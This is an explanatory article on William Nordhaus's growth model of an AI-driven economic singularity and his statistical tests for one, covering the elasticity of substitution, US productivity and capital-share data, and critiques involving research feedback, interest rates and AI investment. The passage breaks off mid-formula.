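# William Nordhaus's test for an economic singularity

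## What Nordhaus meant by an economic singularity, and the growth model behind it

An economic singularity is a point after which progress in computing and artificial intelligence (AI) makes economic growth accelerate sharply. This use of the term comes from William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change. He built a growth model in which such an acceleration can happen, worked out which signs should appear in economic statistics beforehand, and found few of them in US data. He circulated a first draft in September 2015 and replaced it in January 2017 with a revised draft, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). The final article appeared under the same title in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* as Nordhaus (2021). The account of the model below follows the 2017 draft.

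Nordhaus describes an economic singularity as a boundary that information technology crosses, after which economic growth rises rapidly. The same definition appears at the top of the files behind the published article, Nordhaus's *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). Because this definition doesn't give a date, the 2017 draft dates the singularity to the moment when growth passes 20% a year. At that rate an economy doubles in under four years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

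The idea is based on the falling price of computing. Nordhaus wrote that the cost of a standard computation, after inflation, fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. The figure makes more sense as yearly growth in the computing power that a dollar buys. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, had estimated that computer power grew 55% a year between 1940 and 2001. A literal 53% fall every year for 74 years would also have cut the cost by some 24 powers of ten, but the vertical axis of his 2017 chart covers only sixteen. If a dollar buys 53% more computing power each year, cost falls by about 35% a year, and the gain over the period is roughly 46 trillion-fold. That is in line with Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, which estimates that computer performance has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual calculation.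 The pace may have slowed since. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that when new types of chip and cloud computing are included, the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, but more slowly from the mid-2010s.

Computer scientists drew large conclusions from this trend. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation of machines would produce a better one. He called the result an intelligence explosion, and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Later writers projected the computing trend forward to the point where a cheap computer matches the human brain, whose capacity Nordhaus put at around 10¹⁸ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2016 reached about a tenth of that. Nordhaus objected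 that this literature contained no explicit economics. Its writers tracked operations per second, but a fall in the price of those operations does not necessarily affect the growth of an economy that also runs on food, energy and labour.

Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of computer science, wrote in 1965 that computers would in his own time be able to do anything a person can do, yet he expected productivity to keep rising without any great acceleration. He assumed that capital's share (the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers) would stay roughly constant. Nordhaus thinks this assumption was the mistake. If machines can do everything people do, capital's share has no reason to stay constant, and in his model its rise causes the acceleration.

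### Substitution

So the question for the whole economy is how easily information can replace other things. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how strongly the ratio in which people use two things responds to a change in their relative price.

When something gets cheaper, its share of spending rises if σ is above one and falls if σ is below one. Suppose the coach fare between two cities halves relative to the train fare. If the number of coach trips per train trip quadruples, σ is 2, and spending on coaches doubles relative to spending on trains. If the number only doubles, σ is 1 and the shares don't change. If it rises by about 40%, σ is 0.5, and coaches take a smaller share of spending even though people take more coach trips per train trip.

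The same rule applies to a firm choosing between computers and clerks. In the nineteenth century, employers paid a premium for "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once. Calculating machines did the same job and got cheaper, and Nordhaus notes that the demand for such people is now zero outside quiz shows. Computers had made almost no inroads in carpentry, however, as an early reader of the paper pointed out to him.

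Nordhaus's central proposition is that growth will rise, perhaps extremely fast, if information substitutes elastically (σ above one) for what he calls conventional stuff in either consumption or production. If σ is below one in both, rapid improvement in computing eventually stops mattering to the economy, because spending shifts to whatever computers cannot replace.

### When consumers shift their spending

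On the demand side, Nordhaus imagines an economy with two goods, information and handicrafts, made from the same basket of inputs. Productivity rises quickly in information and hardly at all in handicrafts, so information keeps getting cheaper. Growth in total consumption is the average of the two rates of productivity growth, weighted by each good's share of spending, so it changes as those shares shift. This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, who expected slow-improving industries to absorb more and more spending and slow growth. If σ is below one, growth slows as Baumol expected. If it is above one, spending shifts towards information and growth rises, which Nordhaus calls Baumol's cost euphoria.

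The shift in spending toward information can be very slow. The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts changes each year by (σ − 1) times the gap between their rates of productivity growth. With σ at 1.25 and a gap of 10 percentage points, that is 2.5% a year. Nordhaus applies this to computers, which made up about 2.0% of spending in 2000 and whose relative price was falling about 10% a year. Their share would reach 2.6% after a decade, close to what happened, and the shift would add 0.06 percentage points to annual growth.

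Even if consumers end up spending everything on information, the economy grows only as fast as the information sector. Nordhaus doesn't count this as a singularity because growth stays bounded, even if it exceeds the 20% threshold. For example, if a sector with productivity growth of 50% a year took over all consumption, the whole economy would grow by well over 20% a year. The demand side has no feedback, because nothing that consumers buy goes back into production to make the next year's growth faster.

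### When producers shift their inputs

Production does have this feedback, because firms can use part of their output to build more capital. The 2017 model has one product, which people either consume or invest, and two inputs:

Y = F(AK, L)

Y is output, K is the quantity of capital, A is the productivity of capital, and L is labour. AK is effective capital, so ten machines that each do twice the work count as twenty. Nordhaus treats all capital as information capital, meaning computers, software and similar assets. L includes every other input, such as energy and materials, as well as workers. L grows at a constant rate n, and A grows at a constant rate h, which is the only technical progress in the model. Society saves and invests a fixed fraction s of output. With no depreciation in the equation, capital increases by sY a year, so its growth rate is sY/K.

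Output growth is then a weighted average of the growth of the two inputs:

growth of Y = α(h + sY/K) + (1 − α)n

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. Under perfect competition it equals capital's share of income, so Nordhaus can look for it in the national accounts. Growth in the model depends on how α changes as effective capital outgrows labour, which in turn depends on σ.

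With σ below one, effective capital accumulates, but a shortage of the other inputs limits output. Capital's share falls towards zero, output growth falls to n, and output per head stops growing. This result depends partly on the assumption that progress improves only capital, not labour. The economists Jones and Tonetti model the automation of both goods production and idea production, and they also use an elasticity well below one, though theirs is among tasks. Growth in their model accelerates, but very slowly, because some tasks are still left to labour, which improves slowly and holds output back.

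When σ is exactly one (the Cobb-Douglas case), α stays constant and the economy settles into steady growth at n + αh/(1 − α). A capital share of 40% and an h of 10% would give growth of 6.7% a year per head, far above anything the United States has sustained, which suggests that this h is too high. Nordhaus reports that the relative price of computers falls at about 10% a year, but that rate is much too high for buildings and vehicles.

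With σ above one, capital's share rises towards one and labour drops out of the equation. Output becomes proportional to effective capital, Y = cAK with c a constant. Dividing by K gives Y/K = cA, so output per unit of capital rises at the rate h for ever. Growth tends to

h + s(Y/K)

and its second term has no upper limit. Take h at 10% and suppose that sY/K has reached 5%, so that growth is 15% a year. Since sY/K doubles about every seven years, growth at seven-year intervals runs 15%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 90%, 170%. Better capital yields more output from each machine, a fixed part of that output becomes new machines, and these are better still.

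In this limit, the plain quantity of capital falls relative to output, while effective capital rises relative to output and then levels off at a fixed multiple. A capital-output ratio therefore means little unless one knows which capital it counts. The return on capital rises, because a unit of capital earns capital's share times Y/K, and both are rising. Nordhaus writes in the 2017 draft that rates of return and real interest rates fall to zero as growth accelerates, but this does not follow from his equations.

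Nordhaus found the unbounded growth surprising enough to check by simulation, holding labour constant and setting h at 10% and σ at 1.25. Little seems to happen for decades. Growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%, and it exceeds 200% a year after some 70 years. Nordhaus adds that the pattern is the same whenever effective capital grows faster than labour, though slower capital growth delays the singularity by a long time.

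In the simulation, wage growth reaches 200% a year in year 80, even though labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. With a constant σ, wages grow 1/σ times as fast as output per worker, which here is 80% as fast, so they fall ever further behind output. The wage result is less secure than the one for growth because it depends on all labour being of one kind. When Nordhaus divides workers into skilled and unskilled and makes the unskilled perfect substitutes for information capital, their wage falls in step with the price of capital. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models, conclude that wages may rise or fall, depending among other things on natural resources and the direction of technical change.

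Natural resources could also limit growth, since L includes energy and materials. Nordhaus replies with the history of computing. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, drew about 150 kilowatts, while a desktop machine of the 2010s did vastly more on 75 watts, so the energy needed per operation fell about ten-trillion-fold. But such savings in computing do not show that resource use in smelting steel or growing wheat can fall as much. In the model, this physical objection amounts to doubting that σ would stay above one throughout. Nordhaus sees no reason why σ should be constant over time.

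### How far effective capital has to grow

It makes a great difference how far above one σ lies. With constant σ, and no other change in technology, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share moves in proportion to

(AK/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose capital's share starts at 40%, roughly the US level in the mid-2010s, and has to reach 80%, the level at which growth takes off in the simulation. The ratio of capital's share to labor's must then rise sixfold, from two-thirds to four. With σ at 2, the exponent is one half, so effective capital per worker must grow by a factor of 6², or 36. With σ at 1.25, the exponent is one fifth, so it must grow by a factor of 6⁵, or 7,776. The last column of the table shows how long this would take if A grew by 10% a year and the number of machines per worker stayed constant.

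| σ | Exponent | Required rise in effective capital per worker | Years from better machines alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 36-fold | 38 |
| 1.25 | 1/5 | about 7,800-fold | 94 |
| 1.1 | 1/11 | about 360 million-fold | 207 |

Investment shortens all three waits, because in the model the number of machines also grows, and grows faster as output per machine rises. The waits still differ enormously. Estimates of 1.1 and 1.25 would seem close in most empirical work, but the capital required differs by a factor of more than 40,000. At σ = 1 the exponent is zero, so adding capital does not change the share.

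### Fast growth, but from a fixed rate of invention

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point at which a quantity becomes infinite, and Nordhaus's model has no such point. In the limiting case capital at time t is

K(t) = K(0) × exp[(s/h)(Y/K)₀(e^(ht) − 1)]

where (Y/K)₀ is the ratio at the start. This is an exponential inside an exponential. It grows at a fantastic rate, but at every date it is a finite number. Compare an economy in which the growth rate is proportional to output itself: if it starts at 2% a year, output becomes infinite after 50 years. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) observes that Nordhaus's tests do not distinguish between the two kinds of explosion. *Nonlinear Domar aggregation over transforming production networks* (2024) files his theory under extreme exponential growth, which is a little too mild,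 because exponential growth has a constant rate and here the rate itself grows exponentially.

More importantly, h comes from outside the model. Nordhaus chooses its value, and nothing that happens in the economy can change it. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the 2015 draft, wrote that growth in this model accelerates "even though the rate of innovation never changes". The model's feedback loop is capital accumulation, in which capital produces output and part of the output becomes more capital. The 2017 draft mentions Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, in its survey of ideas about AI but does not include it in its equations.

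Nordhaus deliberately left out the loop in which machines speed up research. He knew of growth models in which the economy produces knowledge, and in which growth tends to infinity if research has increasing returns, meaning that doubling the resources for invention more than doubles the pace of discovery. He wrote that economists had not taken that prospect seriously because productivity growth had not accelerated and because it seemed wrong to assume away diminishing returns to research. Trammell and Korinek similarly separate the two loops. In their account, fully automated production, which lets machines replicate themselves, would be enough to raise growth dramatically, while machines that improve themselves by doing research would speed up the change but might not bring it about alone. On that view, Nordhaus modeled the more important loop. But if AI speeds up research on AI, h rises,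 and the waits in the table, which assume a steady 10%, are too long.

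## Nordhaus's case that the singularity is not near

In the simulation, growth stays ordinary for decades before it takes off, so growth figures alone would give a late warning. Computing's share of spending or production costs should rise sooner, because computers can't dominate an economy until it does. Nordhaus calls checks for this rise "substitution tests."

Nordhaus ran his tests on US data, mostly from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The September 2015 draft has one demand-side test and six supply-side tests, and five of the seven fail. The January 2017 draft moves the tests of wages and capital-goods prices to an appendix and adds tests of the elasticity of substitution and mismeasured productivity. He marks three of the later draft's six supply-side tests negative, one ambiguous and two positive.

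| Sign of an approaching singularity | 2015 draft | 2017 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers shift spending to goods that get cheaper | Fails | Fails (separate from the six) |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Fails | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Passes | Positive, about 2100 |
| Capital-output ratio rises ever faster | Fails | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Passes | Positive, over 100 years away |
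| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, ever faster | Fails | In appendix |
| Wage growth accelerates | Fails | In appendix |
| σ between capital and labour is above one | Not a test | Ambiguous |
| Productivity accelerates outside the computer industry | Not a test | Negative |

The numbers below come from the 2017 draft unless the text names the earlier draft. The published article reaches the same conclusion. In its opening pages, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), Nordhaus calls the conclusion tentative and offers the tests as a source of early warning. The evidence is older than the 2021 publication date suggests, because the spreadsheets on consumption and the capital stock that he deposited with the article have last-modified dates of June 2014.

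### Substitution by consumers

The demand-side test uses BEA records of consumer spending and prices in 89 categories, starting in 1929. Nordhaus regressed the change in each category's share of spending on the change in its relative price. The coefficient equals one minus the elasticity of substitution, so a positive value means a category loses share as its relative price falls. For 1929 to 2012 the coefficient was 0.44, which implies an elasticity of 0.56. Pooling the shorter periods gives 0.19, or an elasticity of 0.81. Consumers have tended to spend a shrinking share on whatever was getting relatively cheaper, which is Baumol's original, pessimistic case. The drag on consumption growth is only about 0.1% a year, because the shares have moved little.

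The results for the latest period, 1990 to 2013, are less clear. The coefficient turns negative, at −0.17, and the implied elasticity is 1.17, though a coefficient that far from zero could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Six categories of information technology also gained share as a group while their prices fell. The share of internet services grew especially fast, by an average of 24.7% a year between 1990 and 2012, as their relative price fell by 5.4% a year. But three of the six categories, including video and photographic equipment, got cheaper and lost share.

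### Substitution in production

The supply-side test depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) exceeds one. Nordhaus estimated σ from Bureau of Labor Statistics data on non-farm business, by comparing the ratio of capital income to labour income with the ratio of capital to labour. If capital's share of income rises as capital per worker rises, σ is above one. Whether his estimate exceeds one depends on a single assumption.

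| Period | σ without a time trend | σ with a time trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| 1948–1965 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 0.83 |

The time trend allows for technology that steadily favours one input over the other. Over the whole period, capital's share tended to rise with capital per worker. Without the trend, the extra capital appears to explain this rise, and the estimate of σ is above one. Once the trend is included, a steady drift in technology explains the rise instead, and the extra capital on its own appears to have lowered capital's share.

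The estimates with a trend count against a singularity in two ways. First, they put σ below one. Second, when σ is below one, an input that becomes more productive receives a smaller share of income, so a drift that raises capital's share must come from progress that improves labour faster than capital. Nordhaus's model assumes the reverse.

Nordhaus doesn't choose between the two specifications. When he corrects for errors that persist from one year to the next, the full-period estimates become 1.12 and 0.75, and neither differs significantly from one. So he writes that on this critical parameter "the data speak softly if at all". Even the estimates above one imply a long wait. With σ at 1.19, effective capital per worker must grow more than 70,000-fold to raise capital's share from 40% to 80%. If machines improved by 10% a year and their number didn't increase, that would take 118 years.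 With σ at 1.08, it would take more than 250 years.

The studies that Nordhaus reviewed don't settle the matter either. Kenneth Arrow and colleagues, who introduced this kind of production function in 1961, found elasticities generally below one. Ernst Berndt's 1976 estimates clustered around 1.2, while Robert Chirinko's 2008 survey concluded that the evidence favoured a value below one. In 2014 Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated about 1.25 from a period in which labour's share was falling around the world. Oberfield and Raval built their estimate up from microdata and got 0.7 for US manufacturing.

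Later work leans towards a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, a meta-analysis, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) pooled 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and looked for what makes them differ. The mean estimate was 0.9. They attribute its size to publication bias, to using differences between countries, and to leaving out the equation that describes how firms choose their capital. Without these, the mean drops to 0.3. Chilarescu (2021), in *A production function with variable elasticity of substitution greater than one*, cites evidence from 2020 that the economy-wide elasticity most likely lies between 0.45 and 0.87. An economist's newsletter, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, also puts most estimates well below one. It adds that as societies accumulated capital, returns fell fast enough to keep capital's share from exploding.

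By these figures, "ambiguous" was a generous rating, because growth in the model slows down whether σ is 0.3 or 0.8. Hanson had already noted in *Failed Singularity Model* that the 2015 draft's count of failed predictions left out the evidence for a σ below one. However, all the estimates describe past technology.

These elasticity estimates also cover capital of every kind, including buildings and vehicles, whereas the model is about computers. Few economists have measured information capital separately. The main study Nordhaus found, by Dewan and Min in 1997, put its elasticity slightly above one, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from one. Nordhaus therefore made a rough calculation by comparing the change in each asset's share of the capital stock with the change in its relative price. The resulting elasticity for information-processing equipment is 1.57 for 1929 to 2015,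 but only 1.03 for the 1990s and 0.71 after 2000. For software, it remains above one after 2000, at 1.25.

These numbers are weak evidence because they measure how readily information capital replaces other capital, while the model depends on how readily it replaces workers. The method also becomes unreliable when relative prices hardly change, as in research and development in the 1990s, where it gives an elasticity of 387.

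### Productivity, wages and the price of machines

The model's most direct prediction is that productivity growth will rise. Nordhaus tracks total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth not explained by growth in labour and capital, by decade from 1890 to 2014. TFP growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and fell sharply after 1970, averaging 1.0% a year between 2000 and 2014. Nordhaus calls this result "decidedly negative". He grants that a rise would have proved little, since productivity can speed up for reasons unrelated to computing. The absence of a rise is stronger evidence, because the model requires one as a singularity approaches.

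The TFP figure also implies that capital improves more slowly than the simulation assumed. In the model, TFP growth equals capital's share multiplied by h, the rate at which capital becomes more productive. With a share of 40%, TFP growth of 1.0% a year implies an h of 2.5%, compared with 10% in the simulation. At 2.5%, if better machines are the only driver, the wait lengthens from 38 years to 145 with σ at 2, and from 94 years to more than 360 with σ at 1.25.

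Trends in wages and capital goods prices also counted against a near singularity in the 2015 draft. In the simulation, wages accelerate along with output, and the prices of capital goods fall faster and faster relative to wages. In the US data, both trends slowed. Real wages across the economy rose 1.8% a year from 1960 to 1990, 2.0% in the 1990s and 1.1% from 2000 to 2013. Over about the same periods, the price of capital goods relative to wages fell 1.4%, 1.5% and then 0.5% a year. The wage figures are weaker evidence than the others because the model predicts soaring wages only if all workers are alike.

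### Capital's rising share and the hundred-year wait

Before a singularity, effective capital should also outgrow output, at an increasing rate until close to the end. Nordhaus used BEA figures that correct the capital stock for quality, so they are a reasonable measure of effective capital. For all private fixed assets, the ratio of capital to output fell by 0.5% a year from 1960 to 1990, by 1.2% a year in the 1990s and by 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012. Information capital outgrew output, but by a shrinking margin. The ratio of computers to output rose 21.1% a year in the 1990s and 6.3% a year afterwards, and for software the rate dropped from 10.2% to 3.2%.

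Capital's share of income rose, as it would before a singularity. Nordhaus counts all income other than labour compensation as capital income. By this measure, the share for the whole economy rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year from 1990, and by 0.47 points a year from 2000. If it kept rising at the faster rate from about 40% in 2015, it would reach 80%, the simulation's take-off level, in 85 years, which gives Nordhaus's date of 2100.

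Nordhaus's margin of 20 years either way reflects only the choice of years for the regression, and doesn't cover the slower trend since 1990, which would take around two centuries. He also regards the recent rise as an upper bound. Capital income in this sense includes depreciation, mineral royalties and the earnings of the self-employed, part of which pays for their work. Some economists attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement error, and nobody had shown that computers caused it.

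Information capital also took a growing share of the capital stock. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property, which includes software and research, made up 4.6% of private fixed assets in 1960, 9.1% in 1990 and 10.1% in 2012. Nordhaus projected the share forward at its growth rate since 1960 and found that it would not reach 80% within a century. At the growth rate implied by these figures, it would take nearly 140 years. Software and research account for the recent growth, while the share of computers fell from 0.7% in 1990 to 0.5% in 2012.

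This second date is much weaker than the first. The 80% threshold comes from the simulation, where it applies to capital's share of income. All capital in the model is information capital, so the model gives no threshold for information capital's share of the capital stock. The figures do show that information capital was still a small part of that stock.

One participant in a forum discussion, *link post are we approaching the singularity*, took these dates to mean that Nordhaus thinks a singularity before 2100 is at most about 10% likely. The 2017 draft gives no probability.

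### Productivity gains that the statistics might miss

Nordhaus's case relies on official statistics. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that these statistics miss most of what Silicon Valley produces. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so if the index misses an improvement in quality, it overstates the price and real output comes out too low. Nordhaus agrees that this happens. As of 2016, the Bureau of Labor Statistics made no explicit quality adjustment for mobile phones, although the camera in an iPhone 6, which cost about $20, matched a separate camera priced at $100 to $200. He estimates that the resulting extra photographs are worth roughly $25 billion a year, about a tenth of consumer spending on phones, telecommunications and internet access.

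Nordhaus argues that even if statisticians miss improvements in computing, most of the gains would show up in the productivity of industries that use computers, because businesses buy most information technology (77% of US purchases in 2002). Suppose that better software lets an airline use its fleet more efficiently, and that statisticians miss the improvement in the software. They still count the passengers, so the airline appears to produce more from the same inputs, and the gain is recorded as airline productivity. If hidden progress in business computing were widespread, productivity would be accelerating in industries that use computers but don't make them.

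Nordhaus looked for this in BLS estimates for 1987 to 2014 and did not find it. Computer and electronics manufacturing had by far the fastest productivity growth, at 7.6% a year, but even there the rate fell from 11.0% before 2000 to 4.5% after. Of the 34 industries and industry groups in his table, productivity growth rose after 2000 in 14 and fell in 20. It rose from 2.1% to 3.2% a year in air transport, for example, but fell from 1.1% to −0.2% in trucking. The largest improvement was in data processing and internet publishing, which Nordhaus counts as part of the information-technology sector, so it is not evidence of hidden gains outside that sector.

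The argument works for airlines, steel and corn because statisticians can measure the product. Nordhaus concedes that it works less well for finance and health care, where a better service may not show up in measured output. It also works better for software that firms rent than for computers that they buy, because GDP includes investment. When statisticians miss an improvement in the machines that firms buy, they understate GDP, whatever happens to measured productivity in the industries that use them.

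Consumer purchases have no later stage at which a missed gain could surface. Nordhaus puts these purchases at about 2.5% of GDP and supposes that the statistics understate their productivity growth by 10% a year, which he considers "surely an upper bound". Both drafts give the effect on the whole economy as 0.025% a year, but the correct product is ten times larger:

2.5% × 10% = 0.25% a year

Nordhaus concluded from the smaller figure that the bias "hardly makes a dent" in the productivity slowdown. The correct figure is large enough to matter, at a quarter of measured TFP growth after 2000, but it does not reverse the result of the test. Adding it back would raise TFP growth from 1.0% to 1.25% a year, and if the same bias affected earlier decades, correcting every decade would produce no acceleration. For true growth to be even one percentage point higher than measured, the statistics would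 have to understate productivity growth in consumer technology by 40% a year.

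## The case that the tests could miss a coming singularity

Nordhaus tested for one kind of singularity, in which machines improve at a constant rate and gradually replace other inputs. If AI sped up AI research, the signs might be different or come later. Some of the signs he looked for also do not follow from his equations.

### When machines do the research

Nordhaus left research feedback out of his model partly because, in the models he knew, it makes growth explode only if research doesn't have diminishing returns. That is a good reason if people do the research, but a much weaker one if machines do it.

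To see why, let research raise A, the productivity of capital:

growth of A = R / A^θ

R is research effort, and θ (theta) measures how quickly discoveries get harder to make. When A is 1% higher, research effort must be θ% higher to keep A growing at the same pace. If people do the research, R grows only as fast as the number of researchers. If that number grows 1% a year and θ is 2, the growth of A settles at 0.5% a year.

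Now suppose that machines do the research, so that R is a fixed fraction of output, and that they also dominate production, so that Y = cAK. The growth rate of A then tends to

(1/θ) × s(Y/K)

Because Y/K equals cA, A grows faster the larger it gets. With θ at 2 and sY/K at 5%, A grows 2.5% a year at first, and the formula makes it infinite after 40 years. Steeper diminishing returns delay the explosion, but no value of θ prevents it in this model. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones had likewise shown in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that fully automated research can produce infinite output in finite time.

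The result depends on machines dominating production as well as research. If capital's share of income stayed at 40% and machines took over only research, growth would accelerate only if θ were below two-thirds. Trammell and Korinek expect the effect of automating research alone to depend on whether many machines can usefully work on research problems in parallel.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) makes a historical case for the same feedback. World output growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. In the models Davidson favours, new ideas raised output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. This loop ended around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children, and growth per head in the leading economies has stayed near 2% a year since. AI systems that replace researchers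 would restore the loop, since extra output can pay for more of them. Davidson concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. The ancient figures are very rough, and the Industrial Revolution may have been a single step up rather than part of a smooth acceleration.

Nordhaus himself appeals to research feedback when he answers the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They had modelled a race in which firms automate old tasks while innovation creates new, more complex ones that people do better, so that growth can stay balanced. Nordhaus replied that superintelligent machines would take over the work of automating tasks and do it faster than new tasks appeared. He called this highly speculative and left it out of the equations from which he derived his tests.

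Automated research would still need experiments. If training a test model takes a tenth of a project's time and nobody can shorten it, instant AI work on everything else makes the project at most ten times faster. Experiments also need computing power. A shortage would slow the feedback but not end it, because firms can build more chips and data centres. But the pace would then depend on construction and manufacturing, and the investment would show up in national accounts. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, mention a harsher case, studied by Kording and Marinescu, in which intelligence and physical production are poor substitutes and growth from AI eventually reaches a limit.

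### A threshold that past data cannot show

In an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one critic objected that self-accelerating intelligence would take off only after crossing a threshold, so the effect would be "almost by definition invisible in present data". One of Nordhaus's examples supports this objection. Output per pilot doubles when an aircraft goes from two pilots to one, but becomes infinite when it goes from one to none, so data on the first step are of little use in predicting the second.

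Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with such a threshold. Robots that could do any worker's job are possible from the start, but they cost too much for anyone to build. Until robots are worth building, capital accumulates and wages rise, but capital's share of income is constant and σ is exactly one. With capital's share at 40%, robots become worth building once capital per worker reaches two-thirds of the price of a robot that replaces one worker. From then on, capital and labour are perfect substitutes at the margin. Nordhaus's tests of σ and of capital's share would show no sign of this change until firms built the first robots. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably come at some point, "whether or not economic data suggest that it is imminent".

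Nordhaus answers that the displacement of labour "will flash warning signals" and leave people time to prepare. He is partly right even in the robot economy, because capital's share does not jump when firms start building robots. It rises from 40% to 80% only after capital per worker has grown sixfold, which takes 37 years at 5% annual growth and ten years at 20%. The warning might therefore be short, and some of it would pass before statisticians published the figures.

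According to a summary of Davidson's report, posted as *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, he thinks it plausible that AI would speed up some parts of the economy before the whole. No sector is growing explosively yet, which he accepts as evidence, mainly against explosive growth before 2050.

### What investors expect

Financial markets might react sooner than output, because prices depend on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose watching real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. Less saving means higher interest rates, so rates should rise whether investors expect AI to go well or badly. Chow and colleagues base the argument on a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

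r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the real interest rate over some period, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future (including their chance of dying), g is expected growth, and η measures how much they prefer steady consumption to a rising path. If ρ is 1% and η is 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 20% gives 21%.

A signal that large would be hard to miss, but a bond reflects only the years before it matures. If investors expected growth of 2% for nine years and 20% in the tenth, the ten-year rate would be just 4.8%. The rule also leaves out risk. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-run growth rises to about 7% a year, yet the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point because the growth is so uncertain. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points. Low interest rates on government bonds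 are therefore weak evidence that investors expect nothing unusual.

Wachter and Wachter look at investment instead. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on capital projects in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts put the total at $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027, equivalent to 3.4% of US GDP. They assume that the firms invest up to the point where the last dollar just breaks even. In their model, a firm's best level of capital rises in proportion to its productivity, so they infer from the size of the investment boom that the firms expect productivity in the AI sector to rise 2.7-fold.

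That rise alone would add about 5 percentage points to US output by 2030. The paper then allows for further jumps of the same size, each with a 50% chance in each of two years, which makes the addition range from 5 to 58 points. Its introduction, however, gives about 40 points for the highest scenario, which it calls a singularity. Over four years, 58 points is about 12% a year on top of ordinary growth, probably still short of Nordhaus's 20%. By comparison, Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over ten years.

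The investment method has the advantage that firms lose money if they are wrong, but it still measures only what they believe. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, and many firms had badly overestimated demand. The figures are also rough, because none of the five firms has issued formal guidance for 2027, the spending is worldwide while the GDP is American, and the 2022 baseline includes warehouses and offices. Firms may also invest because they fear falling behind a rival, in which case the spending overstates the profits they expect.

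### Two predictions that point the wrong way

Nordhaus expected the ratio of capital to output to rise ever faster before a singularity, and he wrote in the 2017 draft that interest rates would fall to zero. But in the limit of his own model, where Y = cAK,

K/Y = 1/(cA),  AK/Y = 1/c,  return on capital = cA

As A grows, K/Y falls and the return on capital rises, so interest rates should rise too. Trammell and Korinek also conclude that interest rates should rise. They add that people might save less in response, but under standard assumptions about preferences, saving would not fall enough to stop the acceleration.

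The table compares the long-run outcomes in Nordhaus's model for different values of σ, assuming that the labour force grows.

| | σ below one | σ equal to one | σ above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital / output | Constant | Constant | Falls at rate h |
| Effective capital / output | Rises at rate h | Rises at rate h | Levels off |
| Return on capital | Falls to zero | Constant | Rises at rate h |

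Returns fall to zero only if σ is below one, and in that case no singularity occurs. Nordhaus took the idea that returns would fall from John Maynard Keynes, who expected abundant capital to earn almost nothing. He notes that Keynes's outcome requires a σ below one.

The table also undermines the capital-output test. Effective capital keeps outgrowing output if σ is one or less, so a rising capital-output ratio is no sign of a singularity. The ratio levels off only if σ is above one. Nordhaus found that computers and software outgrew output by a smaller margin after 2000. He counted this against a singularity, but under the model it could be evidence for or against one.

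Nordhaus's quality-corrected figures should measure effective capital, and the ratio for effective capital does not fall in any column of the table. Yet the ratio for all private fixed assets fell. Progress may also have improved labour, which the model rules out. Or the corrections may miss some of the improvement in machines and buildings, so that the figures are closer to plain capital. In that case a singularity would make the ratio fall, although the fall after 2000 was slight.

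The published article keeps an accelerating capital-output ratio as one of its six indicators. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* leaves it out of its own set, on the grounds that each unit of capital would eventually produce more and more output. The ratio might still rise at first if firms install a lot of equipment before automation raises output much. Dropping the test removes one of Nordhaus's negative results, but his finding that productivity growth has not sped up remains.

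### Which capital has to reach 80%

The simulation's 80% threshold refers to information capital's share of national income, since the model has no other kind of capital. It therefore doesn't fit either series Nordhaus applied it to, which were information capital's share of the capital stock and the income of all US capital, including houses and office buildings.

To see how much this matters, suppose that only information capital improves, at the rate h, and that income shares stay fixed. Output per head then grows at

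h × (information capital's share of income) / (labour's share of income)

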